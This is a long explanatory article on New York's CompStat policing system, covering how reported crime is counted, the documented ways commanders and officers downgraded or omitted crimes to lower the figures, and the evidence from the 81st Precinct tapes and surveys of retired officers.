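# Homicide counts and reported crime under CompStat: which police figures stayed accurate under pressure, and why

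## What is CompStat, and what does it count?

CompStat, short for "compare statistics", is a system of police management in which senior officers meet often to review the latest crime figures for each area and question the local commanders responsible. The New York City Police Department (NYPD) began it in 1994, and many other departments have copied it. Recorded crime in New York fell by about four fifths between 1990 and 2009, which made the system famous but also drew suspicion. The police count most of the crimes themselves, and retired officers, auditors and investigators have reported that commanders under such systems manipulated the figures to show less crime. Homicide counts, however, stayed close to the separate counts kept by medical and health authorities.

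### The principles and the meetings

Murders in New York were at an all-time high in 1990. William Bratton, who left the Boston police to become New York's commissioner in 1994, wanted the department to do more to prevent crime and to gather and analyse its crime data in real time. CompStat came out of those two aims. Leadership for Networked World's *A Time for New Measures*, an account of reform in the department, lists its four principles as timely and accurate information, rapid deployment of resources, effective tactics, and relentless follow-up. This means commanders should know where crimes are happening, send officers there quickly, use methods that suit the problem, and check afterwards whether the crimes stopped.

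The pressure comes from follow-up. Several times a week, senior officials reviewed crime trends and asked lower-ranking officers what they were doing about them. According to the same account, these meetings were often combative, with anxious subordinates answering worried superiors with as much data as they could bring. The demand for accurate figures conflicts with the demand for results because the officers who must show results also supply the figures.

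Franklin Zimring (2011), in *How New York Beat Crime*, described the routine behind the meetings. Analysts at a central office in Manhattan compiled serious crimes with their exact locations and mapped them to find concentrations. Patrols then went in force to those spots, such as a bar or a stretch of pavement, sometimes for weeks. The police therefore used the figures to direct patrols as well as to judge commanders. A false figure would make the person who supplied it look better, but it would also send patrols to the wrong place.

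*Reforming to Preserve*, a paper based on an early national survey by the Police Foundation, found that CompStat was spreading quickly among larger police departments. In 2011 the Police Executive Research Forum, a membership body for police leaders, surveyed 326 of its member agencies for a report later published by the US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance (2013). Of the 166 agencies that replied, 79% used CompStat, and 52% reported that they had started between 2006 and 2010, according to Eterno, Verma and Silverman (2014) in *Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting*. About half of the surveyed agencies didn't reply, and the forum's members may be more interested in new management methods than other departments. But even if none of the agencies that didn't reply used CompStat, about 40% of those surveyed did.

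New York's police department revised the system in 2016 under the name CompStat 2.0. It put detailed crime data online and shifted the discussion in meetings from arrests towards convictions, but kept the weekly comparison of recorded crime.

### What a commander faces each week

The department publishes a one-page sheet every week for the whole city and for each precinct, the local area under one commander. Each sheet has three main pairs of columns, which compare the week, the last 28 days and the year to date with the same periods last year. Longer comparisons follow, going back more than thirty years.

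Seven offences make up the total at the foot of the main table. They are the index crimes, which New York also calls its seven major felonies:

- murder (together with non-negligent manslaughter)
- rape
- robbery, which is taking property from a person by force or threat
- felony assault
- burglary, or breaking in
- grand larceny, which is theft serious enough to be a felony
- grand larceny of a motor vehicle, or car theft

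Lesser offences such as petit larceny and misdemeanour assault appear further down the page, outside the total.

The total is a plain sum, so a murder adds as much to it as a stolen car. NYPD's *CompStat 6th Precinct* (2026), the sheet for part of lower Manhattan for the week of 6 to 12 July 2026, lists 671 index crimes for the year so far, down from 744 a year earlier. Grand larceny accounted for 425 of them and murder for none, so a commander trying to lower the total there has to worry mainly about theft.

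The numbers are also small enough that a few reports can noticeably change the percentages. The precinct recorded 25 index crimes in that week, down 37.5% from 40 in the same week of 2025. One more complaint report, the form on which an officer records an alleged crime, would have reduced the fall to 35%. Over the longer period, if the precinct had again had 744 crimes, as it did the year before, it could have shown a 5% fall by leaving 37 of them out of the count, or between one and two a week. These calculations are not evidence that anyone in that precinct did this.

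Comparisons over short periods are noisy even when nobody manipulates the figures. For the last full week of April 2025, NYPD's *CompStat Citywide* (2025) showed murders up 60% for the week, from five to eight, but down 25% for the year to date, from 118 to 88. When a commander has to explain a bad week to senior officers, the increase may well be due to chance.

When one incident involves several crimes, the NYPD records only the most serious. It counts attempted crimes as completed ones, except for attempted murder, which it counts as felony assault. The murder count therefore includes only cases in which someone died. According to the notes to NYPD's *Seven Major Felony Offenses* (2026), the murder count has come from a separate database of shootings and homicides since 2006, while the other six counts come from the general system of complaint reports.

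### Who writes the figures

An index crime other than murder usually enters the count through an officer's description of what a victim said. The clearest official account of the process is the D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *The Metropolitan Police Department’s Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026). In Washington, where police began adopting parts of CompStat in 2002, the responding officer writes a report with the first known details. Supervisors, typically sergeants and lieutenants, check that the report is complete and that the crime is in the right category. Watch commanders or specialist branches also review some offences, including homicides and sexual assaults. Once supervisors approve a report, its data go into the public crime figures.

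New York follows the same basic procedure. A committee of former federal prosecutors, quoted by Eterno and colleagues, wrote in 2013 that supervisors in the precinct review each complaint report before it becomes final. Under CompStat, the precinct's commander must then answer for the total. The officer who writes a report and the supervisor who approves it both work under that commander, whose standing depends on the total.

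None of this makes the figures false. Police departments have always produced their own crime statistics and have always had some interest in low ones. Zimring (2011), in *The City that Became Safe*, begins his assessment of New York with the problem that the police both generate and verify the numbers that bring them praise or blame. An embarrassing annual total puts diffuse pressure on a department. CompStat made that pressure more frequent and more personal by having individual commanders attend meetings where this year's figures are compared with last year's.

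### The reported fall

Recorded crime in New York fell steeply between 1990 and 2009. The figures below show the 1990 counts from the NYPD weekly sheet, the 2009 counts from the department's table of seven major felonies, and the change between them.

| Offence | 1990 | 2009 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Murder | 2,262 | 471 | −79% |
| Rape | 3,126 | 1,205 | −61% |
| Robbery | 100,280 | 18,601 | −81% |
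| Felony assault | 44,122 | 16,773 | −62% |
| Burglary | 122,055 | 19,430 | −84% |
| Grand larceny | 108,487 | 39,580 | −64% |
| Car theft | 146,925 | 10,670 | −93% |
| All seven | 527,257 | 106,730 | −80% |

The two series' totals for 2001 differ by about half a percent, which is too little to affect what the table shows. The city's population grew over the period, so the declines per resident were slightly steeper. Zimring puts them at 82% for homicide, 84% for robbery and 94% for car theft.

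In the table, murder fell by about as much as robbery and burglary, as one would expect if violence and street crime really did fall together. Felony assault fell by less, and it no longer tracks murder. It rose to 29,838 in 2025, about 78% above its 2009 level, while murder fell further, to 309.

### What CompStat gets the credit for

NYPD's *Crime Statistics* page credits CompStat with driving crime down to levels not seen since the 1950s. Recorded crime fell 12% in the year after CompStat was introduced. Route Fifty's *CompStat does reduce crime* (2015) repeated a more specific claim, that CompStat had reduced 63% of the city's crime between 1994 and 2012. Recorded index crime fell by 74% between 1993 and 2012, so that figure would attribute most of the decline to CompStat.

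That is hard to believe as it stands, partly because the fall had started before CompStat existed. The total dropped 18% between 1990 and 1993, and murder dropped 15%. Crime also fell by close to 40% across the United States in the 1990s, and Zimring attributes about half of New York's decline to whatever drove the national one. To estimate what policing contributed, he took the fall in New York outside Manhattan and subtracted the median fall in the other large American cities. The difference was between 21% and 32% of the 1990 level for robbery, burglary and car theft, but only 2% for larceny and 4% for assault.

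Even the larger numbers reflect many changes at once. In the same years, New York hired thousands of officers, concentrated patrols on small high-crime areas, broke up open-air drug markets, targeted guns, and stopped and searched people on a huge scale. Extra officers cannot be the full explanation, because New York outpaced the other cities by the same 21 percentage points both while its force grew by half and while it later shrank by a fifth. Better management may explain some of the rest. Zimring rates CompStat "probably effective" but adds that its specific effect in New York cannot be proven. That seems about right, since nobody has isolated CompStat's effect on crime, and it is difficult to see how anyone could now, with so many changes made together in one city.

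Another difficulty is that most of the evidence for CompStat's success consists of figures that CompStat itself pressed police to lower. The criminologist David Bayley, whom Eterno and colleagues cite, listed 19 influences other than crime itself that can change reported crime, including the number of police and their willingness to record it. He argued in 1983 that nobody should use reported crime to judge the police without evidence that these influences are small or steady. Zimring looked for such evidence in death records, insurance claims and other sources, and found that it largely supported the reported fall in crime.

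### Proxies and drift

New Yorkers wanted fewer robberies, and CompStat tracked this by counting approved robbery reports. That count was a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome people want. A test score is likewise a proxy for what a pupil knows, or for what an AI system can do.

A proxy that undercounts crime can still be useful if it undercounts by the same proportion each year. Suppose officers in a precinct record 80 of every 100 robberies every year. The count is too low, but the percentage change from one year to the next is accurate. If they record 80 of every 100 one year and 72 the next, the count falls by 10% even when the number of robberies stays the same. This is drift, a gap between proxy and outcome that widens while people are rewarded for the proxy. CompStat encourages drift by comparing each year with the last. A commander who understates this year's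 figure has to beat that figure next year, and if crime stays the same, can show another fall only by understating it more.

Campbell's law and Goodhart's law both describe the general problem. The psychologist Donald Campbell wrote in 1976 that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it was supposed to monitor. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

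Neither law predicts which numbers will become inaccurate first, and New York's seven index crimes all became targets on the same day. A measure is hard if the people judged by it can hardly change it without changing the outcome, and soft if they can change it by recording events differently. Changes in police activity can also raise a soft measure. Vital City's *The State of Crime in New York City, Midyear 2026* (2026) points out that recorded fare evasion may rise just because the police are paying it more attention. Most measures lie between hard and soft. An officer who takes a report of an attack has to decide whether it is a felony or a misdemeanour, and often nobody outside the precinct will review that decision. A killing leaves a body, which a medical examiner, the official physician who investigates violent deaths, also has to account for.

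## How can a crime drop out of the count?

Suppose a man is waiting at a bus stop in New York with a laptop bag on the bench beside him. A stranger says he has a knife, takes the bag and walks off. This is a robbery because the stranger threatened force, and it should add one to the precinct's total for the week. But several people have to act before the crime is counted, and each of them can cause it to be left out or recorded as a different crime.

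*Getting the Crime Rate Down* (Seidman and Couzens, 1974) divides the path from an event to a published crime figure into seven stages. An event occurs, someone observes it, the observer tells the police, the police decide whether it was a crime and how to describe it, a superior sometimes reviews the description, the police choose a statistical category, and the figures come out. Ideally, the published figure would change only when the number of events changed, but in practice the five stages in between can change it too.

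### From the bus stop to the weekly total

A crime may go uncounted because the victim never calls the police. Research from the 1960s, cited by Seidman and Couzens, suggested that about a third of robberies and two thirds of burglaries never reached the police. Those crimes are missing from the count without any police misconduct. People who come to trust the police may call more often, so better policing can raise recorded crime.

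If the man does call, the officer who arrives may not write a complaint report, which is called non-recording. In October 2009, officer Adrian Schoolcraft taped a Brooklyn roll call at which a supervisor told the shift not to take a robbery report if the victim wouldn't go back to the detectives. Silverman and Eterno's *Expert Report* for Schoolcraft's lawsuit against the city points out that this broke the department's guidelines. Retired senior officers also told the two researchers that commanders or their aides sometimes went to crime scenes to talk victims out of filing a complaint, according to The New York Times' *Retired Officers Raise Questions on Crime Data*. The New Orleans Office of Inspector General's *A Performance Audit of the NOPD's UCR Reporting of Robbery* (2014) found that police left out known robberies when the victim refused to cooperate, although a refusal doesn't change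 whether a robbery took place.

Non-recording is hard to detect because it leaves no report for an auditor to re-read, though a record of the call may survive. According to Seidman and Couzens, the Washington Post found in 1972 that Washington police had filed no written report on almost 40% of citizens' calls about major crimes. Ernst & Ernst, which audited the department that year, thought such errors were very few compared with the number of offences reported. Some of the calls may have been false alarms or second calls about the same event, which would explain part of the difference between the two findings, but probably not all of it.

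The officer may instead write a report but leave out the knife. This is downgrading, recording a crime as a less serious offence than the facts support. Sometimes the right classification is doubtful. Under the FBI's guidance in the 1960s, for example, a purse-snatching was a robbery only if the thief used more force than it took to get the purse. But police have also downgraded clear cases. In 1971 the Baltimore Sun described an attack on a 61-year-old man that police had recorded as a simple larceny with no injury. The man said that the robber had punched him repeatedly in the face, and that he was wearing a bloodstained bandage when the officer interviewed him. Seidman and Couzens thought robbery harder to downgrade than theft or burglary because there is always a witness who may object, but this case suggests that an officer can ignore the witness.

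Leaving the knife out of the report would not remove the crime from New York's total. The report would describe a theft from a bench, and if the laptop was worth more than $1,000, that is grand larceny, another index crime. If the man had been holding the bag, the theft would be a felony whatever the laptop was worth, because theft from the person is a felony in New York. To remove the crime from the total, somebody has to record a lower value or leave out the theft, for example by calling the laptop lost property. The 2013 committee of former federal prosecutors described paperwork for a complainant who had "lost property" after several people assaulted him.

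Supervisors can also change a crime's category after the officer has finished the report. Officers in a Bronx precinct told Newsday in 2004 that their former commander went over complaint reports two or three times to see whether felonies could be downgraded, according to Silverman and Eterno. In Washington, authorised users could reclassify a report even after its approval, without a second approval or notice to the officer who wrote it, according to The Washington Informer's account of the inspector general's 2026 findings.

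Crimes can also drop out of the count when police merge several into one report. If a man robs people at three bus stops in one evening, a single report covering all three robberies may add only one to the count. In 2004 Robert Zink, then treasurer of New York's patrol officers' union, listed merging among the ways to fake a fall in crime, along with filing no report, turning felonies into misdemeanours, undervaluing property and making it hard for victims to complain. Zink was writing as a critic of the department's management, but other sources on this part of police history also describe each of these practices.

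Splitting a crime into lesser offenses can also keep it out of the count. A news account republished by Communities United for Police Reform, a campaign group, described a case in lower Manhattan in which police recorded the thefts of an iPhone and an iPad as two petit larcenies, while prosecutors treated them as a felony burglary. In Queens, a man showed a razor and threatened to slash shop employees. Police recorded menacing, weapons possession and shoplifting instead of one robbery. None of those three offenses is an index crime.

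Finally, a detective may declare a report unfounded, meaning that no crime took place. Police need this category because some reports are false or mistaken, but they can also use it to remove real crimes from the count. After a Chicago television station ran a week of reports called "Killing Crime" in November 1982, the police department's *Detective Division Reporting Practices* examined how detectives handled unfounded cases. The New Orleans Office of Inspector General found that police there had filed some cases as miscellaneous incidents when they should have marked them unfounded. An auditor can check every robbery marked unfounded, but one filed as a miscellaneous incident is much harder to find.

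One objection is that changing a city's total would take many false reports. The City of New Orleans calculated that changing its 2011 figure of 16,760 major crimes by 5% would have required altering 838 reports, or about 16 a week, by officers who risked their jobs if caught. This is a good argument against the idea that a few dishonest officers could produce a citywide fall in crime, but it is weaker where many supervisors face the same pressure and each has to keep only one or two crimes a week out of the count.

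### The thousand-dollar line

Value is the easiest detail to change, because the officer has to estimate the value of stolen property that nobody can inspect. If the man at the bus stop says his laptop was worth $1,200 and the officer writes $900, a report that already omits the knife becomes petit larceny and drops out of the major felony total. Such decisions could affect many crimes. In the 2016 fiscal year, grand larcenies made up 45,164 of the 105,614 major felonies NYPD recorded, or 43%, although many of them were felonies for reasons other than value.

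According to The New York Times, retired officers told Eterno and Silverman that some commanders looked up stolen items on eBay or in catalogues to find a lower price than the victim had given. The 2013 committee described a desk officer who scratched out the values of items to bring a total below $1,000. Scratching out values is hard to defend, but a second-hand price may well be the right one for a used laptop, and victims who expect an insurance payment have a reason to overstate the value. A precinct that checked prices only for thefts just above $1,000 would be suspicious.

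An analyst with the recorded value of every theft could check whether police are moving cases from above $1,000 to below it. Without manipulation, the number of thefts should change fairly smoothly as value rises. If police are undervaluing thefts to get them under the threshold, there will be too many just below $1,000 and too few just above it, a pattern economists call bunching. Travova (2023) looked for bunching in drug cases in Russia, where the performance system gave police a reason to make offences look more serious. She found evidence that officers had moved recorded drug quantities from below the punishment threshold to above it.

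Bunching just below a threshold doesn't by itself prove that police caused it. People estimate in round numbers, and in New York a theft must be worth more than $1,000 to count as a felony, so a victim's estimate of "about a thousand dollars" falls just short. Thieves may also respond to the threshold. Forty American states raised their felony thresholds between 2005 and 2019, and Billings, Makowsky and colleagues found in *Better stealing than dealing* that theft increased afterwards. A better test would compare reported values around the same threshold before and after the pressure on police changed, which is close to what Seidman and Couzens did in Washington.

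### Washington under Nixon

In 1968, the FBI's national crime index included thefts only if the property was worth $50 or more. That year, as a presidential candidate, Richard Nixon proposed making Washington a demonstration of what the federal government could do about crime. Jerry Wilson became the city's police chief in August 1969, 25 years before CompStat, and he reportedly threatened to replace commanders who couldn't reduce crime in their areas.

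The recorded total fell from 62,229 in 1969 to 59,311 in 1970. Thefts of $50 or more fell by 2,094, which is 72% of the net decline. Patrick Collins, a reporter at the Washington Daily News, then went through police records and found thefts valued at roughly $49. In some of these cases, insurers had paid the victims several hundred dollars more. The police replied that they had always made errors in valuing stolen property. Collins's examples couldn't show whether the errors had increased.

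Seidman and Couzens therefore compared the monthly number of thefts worth $50 or more with the number worth less. Inflation should slowly raise the share worth $50 or more, as it did in other large cities and in Washington until 1969. In 1970 Washington's share dropped sharply. Between July 1967 and August 1969, a month with one more large theft had on average 1.24 more small ones, and the number of large thefts accounted for 81% of the monthly variation in small ones. From September 1969 to June 1971, the figures were 0.31 and about 9%, too weak a relationship to distinguish confidently from none. A Chow test, which checks whether separate lines for the two periods fit much better than a single line, gave an F-statistic of 86, where about 5 would have been significant at the 1% level.

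That number overstates the certainty because, as the authors acknowledge, the test assumes that errors in neighbouring months were unrelated, when in fact they were related. But the break is large enough to see on a graph, and it's hard to think of a real change in crime that would explain it. Washington's police force grew from 2,958 officers in mid-1968 to 5,100 in September 1970. The extra officers may well have prevented thefts, but there is no obvious reason why they would have prevented mainly the expensive ones.

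The results for other crimes were less clear. The comparison suggested some extra downgrading of burglaries and was inconclusive for robbery. The authors also looked more casually at 29 other cities. Baltimore, where patrolmen claimed they were pressured to downgrade crimes, showed a similar pattern, as did five others at some point, but most did not. With that many cities and no fixed date to test, one or two might show such a pattern by chance. The method would also miss any falsification that continued at a steady rate throughout.

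In a second test, closer to a search for bunching, Ernst & Ernst auditors sampled thefts recorded at between $35 and $65 and tried to establish the correct values. The share recorded below $50 rose from 41% in the fiscal year ending June 1970 to 54% and then 64%. After correction, the shares were 32%, 48% and 43%, so the steady rise disappeared. Of the thefts police had recorded below $50, 27% belonged above it, while only 4% of those recorded above it belonged below. Some of this imbalance may come from the auditors' method, since for 1972 they had the victims' own valuations, which are likely to be higher. The audited period also began almost exactly when Wilson took over, so the audit can't show error rates before him.

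In January 1973 the FBI began counting all thefts in its index, regardless of value. Police could no longer lower the index by undervaluing stolen property, but the theft of a chocolate bar now added as much to it as a murder.

Donald Campbell used the Washington case as evidence for what is now called Campbell's law. Seidman and Couzens had quoted his 1969 warning that officials would change their record-keeping once statistics became public indicators. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), Campbell cited them and two other works for the claim that the main effect of Nixon's crackdown was to corrupt the crime figures. That claim goes further than their paper, which concluded that downgrading explained at least part of the fall but did not estimate how much.

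Campbell described his evidence as mostly anecdotal. His other police example concerned clearance rates, the share of recorded crimes that police solve. Officers could raise the rate by not recording a complaint until they had solved it. They also rewarded burglars with lighter sentences for confessing to old cases. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick believed that burglars confessed to some crimes they hadn't committed.

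### Telling falsification from error and new rules

A fall in recorded crime may also come from honest mistakes or a lawful change in procedure, and readers can't tell which from the published total. The direction of the errors is one clue, because officers with no interest in the total should sometimes record a crime as more serious than it was and sometimes as less serious. These errors needn't balance exactly, since some rules are easier to get wrong in one direction, but an imbalance as large as the one in Washington needs an explanation.

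Changes in procedure can usually be dated and traced to an order or a new form, and their effects can be enormous. Chicago's annual count of thefts rose from about 10,000 to about 30,000 when a reforming police chief, Orlando Wilson, changed the bookkeeping. In Philadelphia, a new commissioner found that his predecessors' records had been false for years and set up a central system. The lawful change in procedure raised the city's count of major crimes from 16,773 in 1951 to 28,560 in 1953, which looked like a crime wave.

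The Washington police offered a rule change of this kind to explain what Seidman and Couzens had found. Officers used to write many thefts of $5 or less in station complaint books, which never reached the central statistics. Jerry Wilson ordered an end to the books in November 1969, so the number of small thefts recorded would have risen without any downgrading. Seidman and Couzens tested this reasonable explanation by removing all thefts under $5 and looking at those between $5 and $50, which the complaint books should hardly have affected. The pattern was almost unchanged.

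Changes in how a police department is run can alter its crime figures even when the definition of a crime stays the same. *Uniform Crime Reports as Organizational Outcomes* (McCleary, Nienstedt and Erven, 1982) studied three such changes. In one city, detectives formally investigated every burglary complaint for 21 months. Recorded burglary dropped abruptly when this began and rose abruptly when it ended, which looks more like a change in classification than a change in burglary. In another city, recorded burglary rose by 20% over six months when the police chief retired and an administrative shake-up followed. In the third case, the department took sergeants off dispatching duty, and it sent officers to, and recorded, more calls.

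If the detectives investigating burglaries applied the definition of burglary more carefully than patrol officers did, the lower figure may have been the more accurate one. An analyst who saw only the sudden drop could easily have taken it for manipulation.

Re-reading reports catches only some kinds of falsification. The Chicago Office of Inspector General (2014) compared officers' written narratives of assaults with the categories they had chosen, but did not try to verify the narratives. This check would catch an officer who described a knife and then ticked larceny, but it would miss the report on the laptop if the officer had never mentioned the knife. To find that omission, someone would have to speak to the victim or listen to the emergency call.

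Even a clear misclassification doesn't prove intent. A New York sergeant, Robert Borrelli, gave investigators at least a dozen reports as proof that his precinct was deliberately turning felonies into misdemeanours. The police commissioner, Raymond Kelly, replied that the department had investigated and found the allegations unsubstantiated, according to ABC11's *Cmsr. Kelly speaks out on crime stats investigation*. The reports could show that crimes were misclassified, but proving that somebody did it to lower the crime rate would take other evidence, such as a taped order, a log of who edited which report, or a run of similar changes under one commander that stopped when he left.

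## What is the evidence that New York commanders lowered their figures?

The main evidence is a set of secret recordings from one Brooklyn precinct and two surveys of retired officers. The recordings are detailed but capture only a few supervisors. The surveys reached retirees from across the department, but the researchers asked them what they knew and did not examine crime reports.

### The tapes from the 81st Precinct

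Adrian Schoolcraft, who worked in the 81st Precinct, secretly taped a supervisor telling a shift not to take certain robbery reports. Allinson (2012), reviewing Eterno and Silverman's book about CompStat, *The Crime Numbers Game*, describes another secret recording from the period, in which a supervisor told officers not to take a robbery report if they expected the district attorney to decline the case. Both instructions excluded reports for reasons unrelated to whether a robbery had happened.

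After Schoolcraft presented his evidence, police and ambulance staff entered his apartment and a chief ordered him into custody as emotionally disturbed. Police found a tape recorder on him, but a second one kept running. He spent six days in a psychiatric hospital against his will. Silverman and Eterno point out that a psychologist assigned by the department had said he was no danger to himself or others, and that the duty captain's report left out the recorder police had found. Schoolcraft's lawyers had hired the two researchers as experts for his lawsuit against the city, so their account of that night comes from his side.

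The department's own inquiry is harder to discount. The duty captain sent complaint reports found in the apartment to Internal Affairs, which passed them to the department's auditors, the Quality Assurance Division. In a report dated June 2010, the auditors confirmed nearly all of Schoolcraft's allegations, according to Silverman and Eterno. The department did not publish the report, which the journalist Graham Rayman revealed in the Village Voice in March 2012. Allinson quotes the auditors as writing that the misreporting indicated "a concerted effort to deliberately underreport crime in the 81st precinct." Misclassified reports usually can't establish intent, but here the department's own auditors inferred it, and they had no obvious reason to embarrass their employer.

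That was one precinct out of 76, and most of the evidence from the others is weaker. In the Bronx precinct whose commander reportedly went over complaint reports two or three times, recorded crime fell 26% in three years, then rose 11% in the first ten weeks after he left. The rise could be chance, since ten weeks is a short period. A retired detective told the Village Voice that, while questioning a rape suspect, he discovered six earlier rapes by the same man that police had recorded as lesser crimes, mostly criminal trespass. Heather Mac Donald, the surveys' most detailed critic, wrote in the free-market Manhattan Institute's magazine, City Journal, that the department had confirmed 11 cases of intentional misreporting since 2002 and had removed four commanding officers over them.

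Eleven cases is very few for a department of that size, but the count includes only cases the department caught. The case in the 81st Precinct might never have been discovered if one officer hadn't carried a recorder. Serving officers also had reason to keep quiet. Besides what happened to Schoolcraft, the department suspended Adyl Polanco, another officer who made recordings, and transferred Sergeant Borrelli to the Bronx after he made his allegations. Retired officers have less to lose, so Eterno and Silverman surveyed them.

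### The captains' survey

John Eterno is a retired NYPD captain who teaches at Molloy College. Eli Silverman is an emeritus professor at John Jay College of Criminal Justice who had written a generally favourable book about the department's reforms. In 2008 they sent an anonymous survey to about 1,200 retired members of the Captains Endowment Association, the union for captains and higher ranks. They received 491 completed questionnaires and interviewed more than 30 of the respondents.

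According to City Journal, 157 of 309 respondents who had served under CompStat knew of crime reports that had been changed. Of the 160 people who answered a follow-up about how ethical those changes were, about 54% called them highly unethical, 24% moderately unethical, and 22.5% ethical.

The follow-up question matters because supervisors are supposed to change a report when the first classification was wrong, so the 51% includes some people who had seen only legitimate corrections. The 54% of that group who called the changes highly unethical come to about 86 people, or 28% of the 309. That is still a lot of senior officers, but it's about half of the 51%.

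*NYPD's Compstat* (Eterno and Silverman, 2010), a paper on this survey, found that managers felt significantly more pressure under CompStat, especially to reduce index crime, and that this pressure helped explain unethical reporting. It also argued that the demand for honest figures had weakened, but the evidence for this was weaker. According to City Journal, captains who had retired before 1995 rated the demand for integrity in crime statistics at 7.18 out of 10 on average, and later retirees rated it at 6.52. Mac Donald objected that the two groups may not have used the scale in the same way.

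She had other complaints about the study. The researchers had not asked whether respondents had witnessed manipulation or only heard of it. The published results did not show when in the CompStat years respondents had retired, or how many of the earlier retirees also knew of changed reports. The captains' union, which had its own objections to CompStat, had paid for the research. She also argued that after one notorious case, everyone could answer yes to a question about awareness. Every retired editor of The New York Times, she wrote, would be aware of a reporter inventing quotes, because they would all have heard of Jayson Blair.

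### The 2012 survey

The second survey, financed by Molloy College, met some of these objections. In March 2012 the researchers emailed 4,069 retired officers of all ranks listed in an NYPD database, and 1,962 (48%) answered. This time they asked whether officers had "personal knowledge" of reports changed "to make crime numbers look better than they were", which rules out honest corrections. They also asked what year each officer had retired.

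When the first results came out that summer, HuffPost reported that more than half of the 871 respondents who had retired since 2002 said they personally knew of manipulation. Over 80% of those knew of three or more cases in which someone had rewritten a report to downgrade a crime or deliberately failed to take one. Paul Browne, the department's spokesman, replied that the researchers had not explained how they constructed the sample.

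In a 2014 Justice Quarterly paper, Eterno and colleagues, including Arvind Verma, dropped 45 people who had retired before 1981 and 147 who gave no usable retirement year, which left 1,770. They then compared those who retired before CompStat, under Mayor Rudolph Giuliani, and under Mayor Michael Bloomberg. The pressure figures below are average ratings, from 1 (least) to 10 (most), of how strongly management pressed precinct officers to do each thing.

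| | Retired 1981–1993 | Retired 1994–2001 | Retired 2002–2012 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Knew of reports changed to improve the figures | 30.3% | 34.5% | 55.5% |
| Pressure to reduce index crime | 4.46 | 5.45 | 6.36 |
| Pressure to downgrade index crimes | 3.77 | 4.16 | 5.63 |
| Pressure to report crime accurately | 5.25 | 5.75 | 5.28 |
| Pressure to obey legal rules | 6.35 | 6.59 | 5.95 |

The first column gives the comparison Mac Donald had asked for. Three in ten officers who retired before CompStat existed also knew of reports changed to improve the figures, so CompStat did not introduce the practice. The difference between 30.3% and 34.5% is small enough that it could be due to chance. Recorded crime had fallen by more than 60% by 2001, so if the officers' answers are a fair guide, most of New York's reported fall came before knowledge of manipulation became much more common. Eterno and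 colleagues suggest that CompStat was productive at first and that commanders began manipulating the figures as further reductions became harder.

The groups are hard to compare because they were describing periods of different lengths. The researchers told anyone who had retired in 1994 or later to answer only about events from 1994 on, and told earlier retirees to consider their whole careers. Someone who retired in 1996 was therefore describing two or three years, while someone who retired in 2010 was describing about sixteen. A longer period gives more chances to learn of a case, which would raise the figures in the last column even if manipulation was equally common throughout. A person who retired in 2005 may also have been thinking of something that happened in 1996. Manipulation may have become that much more common under Bloomberg, but the jump to 55.5% doesn't show that it did.

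Among recent retirees who knew of any changed reports, 91% knew of three or more, and about half chose the top category of five or more. The shares were nearly identical among those who had retired before CompStat. More people knew of manipulation in the later period, but they didn't report knowing of more cases each.

The ratings for accuracy also complicate the researchers' earlier claim. In 2012, the most recent retirees reported about the same pressure for accurate figures as officers from before CompStat, and those who retired in CompStat's first years reported slightly more. The pressure to show less crime, by contrast, changed over the whole period.

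### How much does pressure explain?

Eterno and colleagues next used logistic regression to estimate how several factors together related to whether an officer knew of reports that had been changed to improve the figures.

Pressure to downgrade was the strongest predictor of a yes. Each additional point on the scale multiplied the odds of a yes by 1.36, which would raise a 30% chance to about 37%. Each additional point of pressure to reduce index crime multiplied the odds by 1.11, and each year later that an officer retired multiplied them by 1.04. Pressure to report accurately lowered the odds, multiplying them by 0.88 per point. Rank, race, gender, education and marital status made no clear difference. The full model predicted 75% of the answers correctly, compared with about 56% for guessing "no" every time.

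These results support the idea that pressure leads to manipulation, but less strongly than they seem to. An officer who says that supervisors pressed people to record index crimes as lesser offences will very likely also say that he knows of cases, because the two questions are nearly the same. Each officer also answered both questions on the same occasion, so one with a grudge against the department might both rate the pressure as high and report manipulation.

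Pressure to reduce index crime is a fairer test, since a commander can demand less crime without wanting false reports. Its average rating rose by 1.9 points from the first group to the last, which the model estimates would multiply the odds of a yes by only about 1.2. This estimate may be too low because the model holds pressure to downgrade constant. A commander under pressure to reduce crime may pass it on as pressure to downgrade, and the estimate excludes that indirect effect.

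Officers who retired in the same period also disagreed a good deal about the pressure to downgrade. The paper's variance figures imply that retirement period accounts for only about 7% of the variation in officers' ratings of that pressure. Some of the rest presumably reflects real differences between precincts and commanders.

### Who answered, and what did they know?

In *Is the NYPD Juking Its Stats?*, a commentary published by New York University's Marron Institute, Fuller objected that the respondents had selected themselves. Officers with a complaint may have been keener to reply, especially as the invitation said their answers might influence policy. The researchers argue that the sample should lean in the department's favour, because everyone in the database had chosen to register with their former employer and volunteered to help it in emergencies. Both effects are plausible, and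 nobody knows which is larger. But 758 respondents said they knew of manipulation, which is 19% of everyone invited, even if nobody who ignored the email knew of any.

Hearsay is a more serious problem. Eterno and colleagues chose the words "personal knowledge" to exclude rumour, but they concede that it could come from a third person. The timing made this worse, because they sent the survey on 26 March 2012, less than three weeks after the Village Voice revealed the auditors' report on the 81st Precinct. A recent retiree who had followed that story might well have felt he knew of manipulation.

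But some second-hand knowledge is good evidence. One respondent who retired in 2003 explained that detectives received copies of every complaint report and could see when a later form changed the classification. A detective in that position had seen the documents from before and after the change, though he had not watched anyone make it.

Several officers may also have been describing the same incident. Mac Donald made this point about the captains who knew of highly unethical changes, whose answers might have referred to 87 incidents or to 17. Eterno and colleagues call such overlap "highly unlikely" in the 2012 survey because the respondents retired in different decades, had worked in many different commands, and gave no sign of repeated events in their written comments. This is the weakest of their replies. They list 97 local commands (76 precincts, 12 transit districts and nine housing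 police areas). The 860 recent retirees who answered the question average about nine per command, and many had served in more than one, so some overlap seems almost certain.

### Why half the officers doesn't mean half the crimes

The surveys measure the share of officers who knew of manipulation. That share can be higher or lower than the share of reports that were false, so the surveys don't show that police falsified half of New York's crime reports or that the true crime rate was twice the published one.

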